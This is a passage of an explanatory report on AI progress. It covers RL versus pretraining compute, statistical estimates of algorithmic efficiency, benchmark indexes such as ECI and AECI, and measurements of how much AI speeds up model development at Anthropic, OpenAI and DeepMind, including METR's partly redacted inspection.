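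A base model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from the same amount of RL. The same pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These results support Pachocki's view that pretraining plays the leading role, at least in small models.

On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced wrong ones. Single-attempt scores kept rising with more RL, but for the larger networks the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts stayed flat or fell slightly.

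Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a network of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because extra pretraining helped less and less. The largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

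### The claim that post-training was 30 times cheaper

*AI in 2025* claims that in 2025 an extra unit of compute was about 30 times more efficient in post-training than in pretraining, but it gives no calculation. Let r be RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, and let w be the benefit of increasing RL compute by 1% divided by the benefit of increasing pretraining compute by 1%. An extra FLOP of RL then brings w/r times as much improvement as an extra FLOP of pretraining, so the figure would be right if w/r were about 30.

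Outsiders disagree about w, the effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute relative to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of tripling post-training with tripling pretraining implies that w was at least 1. Ord estimated that a millionfold increase in RL compute matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, or six factors of ten against two, which would make w a third. His estimate combines the slopes of OpenAI's charts with two older studies of training and thinking time, one of them on board games.

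| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Advantage of RL if w = 1 | Advantage of RL if w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ord's illustration for o1) | 100× | 33× |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 27× | 9× |
| 10% (Ord's illustration for o3) | 10× | 3.3× |
| 100% (xAI's chart for Grok 4) | 1× | 0.33× |

A figure of 30 is therefore plausible for the first reasoning models on either estimate, but not for a model like Grok 4. The calculation also leaves out the cost of creating RL tasks and the longer answers that RL encourages, which make every use of the model more expensive. Epoch's example of a tenfold saving doesn't support the figure either, because the post-training budget was the same in both cases and the saving came from a better method.

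The same calculation gives a rough idea of when to train a new base. Suppose a developer has used one unit of compute each on pretraining and RL. Ten times as much RL on the old base would take nine more units. If w is 1, a new base would need ten units of pretraining to match this gain, plus at least one to repeat the RL, so extending RL on the old base takes slightly less compute. If w is a third, the new base would need only 2.2 units of pretraining, for a total of about 3.2, and extending RL takes almost three times as much compute. When RL is only 1% of pretraining, extending it takes far less compute than training a new base for either value of w.

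Ord wrote in November 2025 that RL could be scaled cheaply for perhaps only another jump or two, and feared that developers were losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had predicted that growth in RL compute would slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is evidence against Ord's broader fear, because it shows that pretraining began to improve quickly again. It also fits the cost calculation, which favours improving the base model once RL becomes expensive. OpenAI's plan for its largest RL run yet fits too, because a larger base model lowers RL's share of total training compute and makes further RL relatively cheap again.

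## Statistical studies of progress across many models

The RL experiments, like those on architecture and data, used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Other researchers collect the scores, dates and estimated training compute of released models and use statistics to work out how much of the improvement came from compute.

### Separating compute from time

Most of these studies use some version of one formula:

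K = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × (years) + constant

K measures capability, a is the gain in K from ten times as much compute, and b is the yearly gain when compute stays the same. Everything else that improves with time counts towards b, including algorithms, architecture, data and, if K comes from benchmarks, post-training.

Each year of other improvements adds b to K, so a developer who wants to reach the same K a year later can do it with a compute term that is smaller by b, which means log₁₀(compute) can be lower by b/a. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 10^(b/a) a year. If it falls sixfold, b/a is log₁₀(6), or about 0.78, so a year of other improvements raises K about 78% as much as a tenfold increase in compute does.

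Finding a and b separately is hard because developers use more compute every year, so the newest models are usually also the largest. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on some index while their compute grows fourfold, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase. Any pair of values for which 0.6a + b = 14 then fits the record equally well:

| Points per tenfold compute (a) | Points per year at fixed compute (b) | Yearly fall in compute needed |
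|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | about 160× |
| 10 | 8 | about 6× |
| 15 | 5 | about 2× |

To choose between the rows, researchers need models that break the pattern, such as small recent models, or models of different sizes that a developer trained at the same time with the same recipe. Even then, a modest error in a has a large effect because the ratio b/a is an exponent.

### Pretraining loss from 2012 to 2023

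Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured the capability of 231 language models by their pretraining loss. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 5.3). Gundlach's retraining experiments were designed to explain a 22,000-fold gain based on this study.

Epoch also divided the credit for lower loss using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. More compute and training data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and new algorithms for 5 to 40%. The share from algorithms fell after about 2018, when developers began to increase compute faster.

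The study estimated that the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, or a gain of 2× to 4×, which agrees with the 3.7× from retraining. It estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of progress, or a little under 8×. Retraining gave about 8× in small runs but 352× at 2023 compute budgets. A formula with a fixed value of a can't represent an advantage that grows with compute, so part of that advantage is counted in b as new progress each year.

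On these grounds, the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. That goes a little too far, since developers did need less compute each year. But the rate is a poor guide to how much new inventions will add once everybody uses Transformers. It should also be treated with caution because Epoch got a wide range of rates when it checked dozens of versions of its statistical model.

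### One scale from 38 benchmarks

Benchmark scores, unlike pretraining loss, also reflect post-training. But a benchmark cannot rank models if they all score 0% or all score 100%, and on most benchmarks scores go from 0% to 100% within a few years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

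score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%. Epoch AI compares capability (C) to a chess player's rating and difficulty (D) to a chess puzzle's rating.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The fit still works because benchmarks overlap. If one group of models took tests A and B and another took B and C, the results on B connect A to C. The team set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

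Epoch publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points. Capability scores also correlate with METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Among models with both measures, the capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. In the team's formula, each additional ECI point corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer.

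### A sixfold fall a year, with a wide margin

Ho and colleagues estimated a from three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. They then used a to work out b from how fast the best models had improved beyond what their compute explained.

| Family used to estimate a | Units gained per tenfold compute | Units gained per year at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
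|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6× |

On average, ten times as much compute corresponds to a gain of about 9 ECI points, and a year of other progress to about 7, close to the middle row of the earlier example. The best models gained a total of 0.55 units a year, so improvements other than compute supplied a little over half. Across the three families, the yearly gain from these other improvements ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 units, and their share of the total from under a fifth to about nine-tenths. The best-known estimate of how recent progress divides between compute and other improvements is therefore compatible with almost any split.

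The formula also assumes that a is the same at every size, which may be wrong. On Epoch AI's index, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. If Meta trained all three on the same amount of text, compute rose about ninefold at the first step and sixfold at the second, so the score rose about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute at the first step and fewer than 5 at the second. Scores for small models are uncertain by several points, but a value of a below 5 at the frontier would imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls more than a hundredfold a year. That is hard to believe, so a straight line probably describes the largest models poorly.

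### Catching up with an earlier score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls, without estimating a. The score is on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The paper takes the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in compute.

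The author repeated this at score levels five points apart and found yearly falls ranging from 2× to 30,000×. The median was 16×, and the average on a logarithmic scale, weighted by the author's judgement, was 57×. The author forecast a fall of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2× and 200×.

One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Outsiders widely believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training recipes, so the next company to reach the same score looks extraordinarily efficient. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there with far less estimated compute about a week later, too soon for anyone to have invented a tenfold improvement in between.

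The author reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result. But the method is not precise, since removing two models cut the average by almost a quarter. It is also unusually sensitive to errors in compute estimates because it picks out the lowest estimate at each score, and a few wrong entries led an early version to give 200×. When Ho and colleagues tried much the same method as a check, their estimates ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and they judged the method unreliable.

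A comparison of two Alibaba models makes it plausible that the training compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor in the tens each year. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote far more text at a similar price per token, so some of the compute saved in training was offset by the extra compute needed to use it.

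### Prices at a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. They then fitted the logarithm of this cost as a function of the model's score and the date. This rearranges the formula from the start of the section and replaces training compute with the price of running a model.

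GPQA-Diamond had the most price data of the three benchmarks, with 138 prices for 93 models from April 2024 onwards. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year among the best-value models. Including every model roughly halved that rate. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had only 21 prices, too few to establish that the cost fell.

Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and more efficient models can all lower prices. To isolate efficiency, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell near cost, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3× a year. It was 31× a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7× for those in the lowest.

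*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the 3× to distillation. As the largest models improve, small models distilled from them pass scores that once required a large model. That would reduce the cost of running a model of a given ability, but not the cost of training the next large model.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Measure of performance | What falls | Models that set the rate | Fall per year |
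|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining loss | Training compute | All language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | ECI | Training compute | Most capable at release | about 6× |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | Training compute | Least compute at each score | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Three benchmarks | Cost of running the model | Best value at each score | about 3× |

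The two figures of 3× agree by coincidence, since one concerns training and the other concerns use.

The difference between 3× and 6× is roughly what one would expect from measuring progress with benchmarks instead of loss. Benchmarks reflect the gains from RL, which until recently took little compute, so those gains counted mostly as efficiency. The benchmark figures are also higher because reasoning models write more, and neither study adjusts for the tokens a model uses to reach its score.

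Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× is lower than MIRI's 16× or more mainly because the two measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how much better the best models would become if compute stopped growing, while the MIRI study estimated how soon somebody could reproduce an existing ability. A follower can borrow the leader's methods and train on its answers, which makes catching up faster. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, though outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. The lower estimate is the relevant one for explaining why each generation of frontier models improves on the last.

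The cost of matching an older model does not always fall quickly, either. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 seven years later for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving. According to a guess in the blog post, cheaper hardware supplied 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, better use of the chips 2.5× and better data 8×. Without the hardware savings, the reduction is 100×, or only 1.9× a year. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the price study also found that prices fell most slowly at low scores. Reasoning training, which helps a great deal on hard tests, plays no part in matching GPT-2.

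Multiplying an efficiency estimate by the growth of compute can count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but a study that assumes 60% utilisation throughout has already counted it as compute. According to the post, this may partly explain Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of efficiency gains of about 4× a year.

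### The index before and after reasoning models

The ECI doesn't require compute estimates, so errors in them don't affect its trend. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set a new record when they came out. The ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained 6 points a year. The thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, gained 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points above the other one.

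By 1 September the trend line had reached about 165, but no model had beaten Fable 5's 162.5. The shortfall is small, and the data end before the autumn releases.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain. The timing fits poorly with the usual explanation, reasoning models, because the first of these came out five months later. Ho and colleagues found the same April break, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

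Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. It uses four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways, for instance by using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a set date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the following six months.

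On the first three measures, two separate lines for models with and without reasoning did best, and progress was two to three times as fast on the reasoning line. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where RL works best, so the acceleration may be real but narrower than the index suggests.

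The compute of record-setting models probably grew less than fourfold a year in the two years before reasoning models. The much cheaper GPT-4o, for example, beat GPT-4 on the index. If compute had grown fourfold a year, and ten times as much compute is worth 9 points, compute alone would have added 5.5 of the 6 points gained each year, leaving little room for algorithms or data.

### What a point on the index is worth

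Comparing slopes makes sense only if a one-point gain means the same at 130 as at 160. The choice of an S-shaped curve determines the size of a point, and nobody can check that choice directly. The hardest benchmarks cause the most trouble because they are new and few models do well on them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight without adding information.

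A single number also doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their index scores and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models showed the reverse.

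Anthropic's version, the AECI, suggests how much the mix of benchmarks matters. Anthropic's December 2026 scores agree closely with Epoch's for the older models o1 (142.5 against Epoch's 142.7) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (140.5 against 141.8). For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's score is 169.9 and Epoch's is 162.5, a gap equal to about half a year of progress at Epoch's rate. Anthropic's more favourable test settings for Claude may explain part of the gap.

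### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 against the trend

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It calibrated the index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of these benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide margin of error.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, compares both models with a trend line that Anthropic fitted to eight of its models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, or 1.1 a month. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

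Anthropic also measured how much steeper the trend had become and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. The largest ratio comes from a break at Opus 4.6, so the new slope is based on two models released two months apart. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

The jump looks ordinary for the industry as a whole. Epoch does not list Mythos Preview, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's scores that puts it at about 161 on Epoch's public index, probably a little lower. Epoch's line was at 159.6 that week, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 two weeks later. Opus 4.6 had been about 2 points below the line in February, so Anthropic was partly catching up.

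Opus 4.7 illustrates how much the comparison matters. It was on trend for Anthropic but almost 4 points below Epoch's line for the industry.

### What the price suggests about Mythos Preview's size

*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* lists the model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same price as Opus 4.6. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much, and infers that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same number of tokens, training took about five times as much compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would add about 6 points, close to the 5.8 that needed explaining.

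Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads the smaller model's return to trend as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* points to Mythos Preview's much higher scores on tests of memorised facts such as SimpleQA, where extra parameters seem to help most.

The evidence is too weak to support so close a match. The figure of 9 points comes from Llama models, and the three families give a range of roughly 5 to 8 points for a fivefold increase. The fivefold difference in price also need not reflect a fivefold difference in size, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers and had little reason to price it low. Two months later it sold Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss, for less than half as much. If the two share a network and the chips had not changed, Mythos Preview cost at most about 2.5 times as much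 to run as Opus 4.7. A 2.5-fold increase in compute would account for fewer than 4 of the 5.8 points, and better data, algorithms or RL would have to explain the rest.

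## Measurements of how much AI helps build new models

AI models now do part of the extensive work of improving data, algorithms and RL. Agents write and debug training code, prepare data and monitor training runs. They help people improve the data, algorithms and architecture faster, but their labour is not a separate ingredient of the finished model. The statistical studies therefore count most of its effect in the yearly gain at fixed compute. When agents help engineers keep more chips in use, the benefit can appear as extra compute instead.

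### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does half of the work ten times as fast. That half shrinks from 50 days to 5 and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and the overall speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8×. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

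| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

Once AI is fairly fast at a task, making it even faster saves little time, and increasing the share of work it can do matters much more. In the example, the slow half takes 50 of the 55 days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks in its own laboratory. Waiting for chips to finish an experiment is also part of the slow work.

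The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it leaves out the benefit of experiments they would have skipped without cheap agents. Those extra experiments are probably worth less than the ones they would have chosen first.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall effect from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and past efficiency gains in pretraining and RL. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

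In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that some METR staff disagreed among themselves.

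The main public evidence comes from the AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

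The choice of models also affects the measured acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. As with Anthropic's loss figures, including unreleased models only at the end makes the curve look too steep, but the effect seems modest. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7× in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer unreleased models.

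METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This fits Kaplan's later disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes its research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the same share implies that AI makes research about 1.2 times as fast.

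The 80% is the least certain part of the estimate. METR itself thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the curve turned upwards. One candidate is nostalgebraist's explanation for the upturn, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning RL later than OpenAI. That would have steepened the curve even if AI had done no research.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from company-wide gains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys for its small sample and its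 framing, and noted that people judge such gains poorly. The polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 2×.

The AECI also covers only tasks that are easy to check, where RL works best, so progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

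### Evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed.

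Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the removed details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

Outsiders can therefore check METR's finding about the bend in Anthropic's AECI scores much better than its finding about whether AI caused it. Anthropic has since published the scores for many of its models, so anyone can draw the curve and argue about where it bends. The evidence on the cause is in records that only METR and Anthropic have seen, such as how the efficiency of pretraining changed as staff used more AI. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that this private evidence is stronger than the public case. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much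 of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

The inspection uncovered a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which outsiders could not have found. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the speedup might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97× from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it led readers to expect a much lower number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research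 group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### The developers' own measurements

Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work. If that work took no time, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this is how AI mainly helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

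In its September report, OpenAI found that its agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose from January to July. This held for tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would take. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This limits the overall gain, because the time people spend steering agents stays in the part of the formula that AI doesn't speed up.

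The success rate covers only tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, presumably ones they expected an agent to manage, so it can overstate how much of their research AI can do. It can also understate progress from month to month, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, though planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown. It expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than any of these figures. This is consistent with Pachocki's account of the 2026 fall in pretraining loss, which attributed only a small part of the fall to automation.

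Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff, but METR's objections to Anthropic's surveys apply to this sample too.

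The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, about 1.3 times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more investment and compute rather than to help from AI.

Two others at Google have described the role of AI differently, though neither gave a measurement. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

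### Models that propose training changes

Researchers can also test directly whether a model has good ideas about training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a training recipe and the results of earlier attempts, and asked it to propose a change to the architecture, training objective or optimiser. A second model wrote the code. The team then trained a small network from scratch with the change and measured how much lower its loss was than with the original recipe.

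They used RL to make the first model better at this, but running a real experiment for every proposal would have cost too much. Training one network of 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip. RL would need around 25,600 such trials, or 1.15 million chip-hours, costing more than $16 million. The team instead had another language model predict each proposal's result based on 100 real experiments. From time to time they ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the true results to that model's records. Without these checks, the predictions eventually became worse than random.

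After this training, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B proposed changes that lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte on next-token models that were not part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model without this training, lowered it by an average of 0.0065. Before training, Qwen's proposals made the networks worse on average. Afterwards, 39% of its proposals still made them worse, but a developer with enough chips to test the proposals can discard those.

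The experiment shows that a model can learn some of the judgement that OpenAI's agents rarely exercise. But a network of that size takes only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, millions of times less than a 10^26 FLOP run, so the proposals, like the NanoGPT speedrun's tricks, may not carry over to large models.

### Mirendil's one-researcher base model

On 22 October 2026 Mirendil, a start-up founded by former Anthropic researchers, announced that one researcher working with AI agents had pretrained a base model for programming, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) relays the company's account, in which the agents did more than 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting, while the researcher chose the direction, checked results and stepped in at key moments. Mirendil says it used only public data,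 with no synthetic text or distillation. It reports that, at predicting the code in seven repositories kept out of the model's training data, Mirendil-Base came second to Kimi K3 and ahead of the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These claims all come from Mirendil, which announced a $1 billion funding round three weeks later, according to Chen, in *Mirendil's $1 Billion Series A*. The $10 million budget is plausible. At the $140 million estimated earlier for 10^26 FLOP, it would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than it took to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison favours a model that specialises in code, as Magic's tests did. The agents could also draw on recipes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have published, so the project is better evidence that AI can replace engineers in a known process than that it can invent the next improvement. Mirendil does not describe the system as fully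 autonomous, and expects compute, data and researchers' judgement to become the limits.

### Why the accounts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. If writing code once took a quarter of researchers' time and AI now does it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 1.3 times as fast, even though AI writes nearly all the code. DeepMind's figures of 75% of code and a 1.3-fold rise on the index can therefore both be right.

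DeepMind's finding also conflicts with METR's less than it seems from the headlines. DeepMind's 1.3-fold acceleration is not statistically significant, and about half a year of scores is too little to tell whether there was no acceleration or considerably more. METR's lowest plausible figure for Anthropic was also 1.3-fold. The two companies may still differ, since METR's data covered a longer period and Anthropic's staff may rely on AI more heavily.

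Each source also had incentives that could have skewed its claims. DeepMind published its figures in a safety report, where a large speed-up would have made it harder to rate the risk as low, while Brin and Kavukcuoglu were talking about products. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize rapid progress, which appeals to investors before a share sale, and a reason to play it down, because it makes the public harder to reassure. OpenAI was judging whether it had met its own target of an "automated research intern" by September, and concluded that it had.

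Compute and AI also overlap as explanations. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the chips that run those agents are part of OpenAI's investment in compute. DeepMind could therefore credit Argon's score to greater investment, and Kavukcuoglu could credit recent gains to AI, when both were partly describing the same chips.

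## Evidence developers offer when they release a model

Developers usually release a model with a launch post, which gives benchmark scores, prices and examples of impressive work, and a system card, which reports capability and safety tests. Customers with early access add testimonials, and outside testing firms publish their own scores within days. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) suggested that a launch now needed new tools and answers to customers' concerns as well as a more intelligent model.

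Two launches in November 2026 show how useful this material is as evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, which it offers only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

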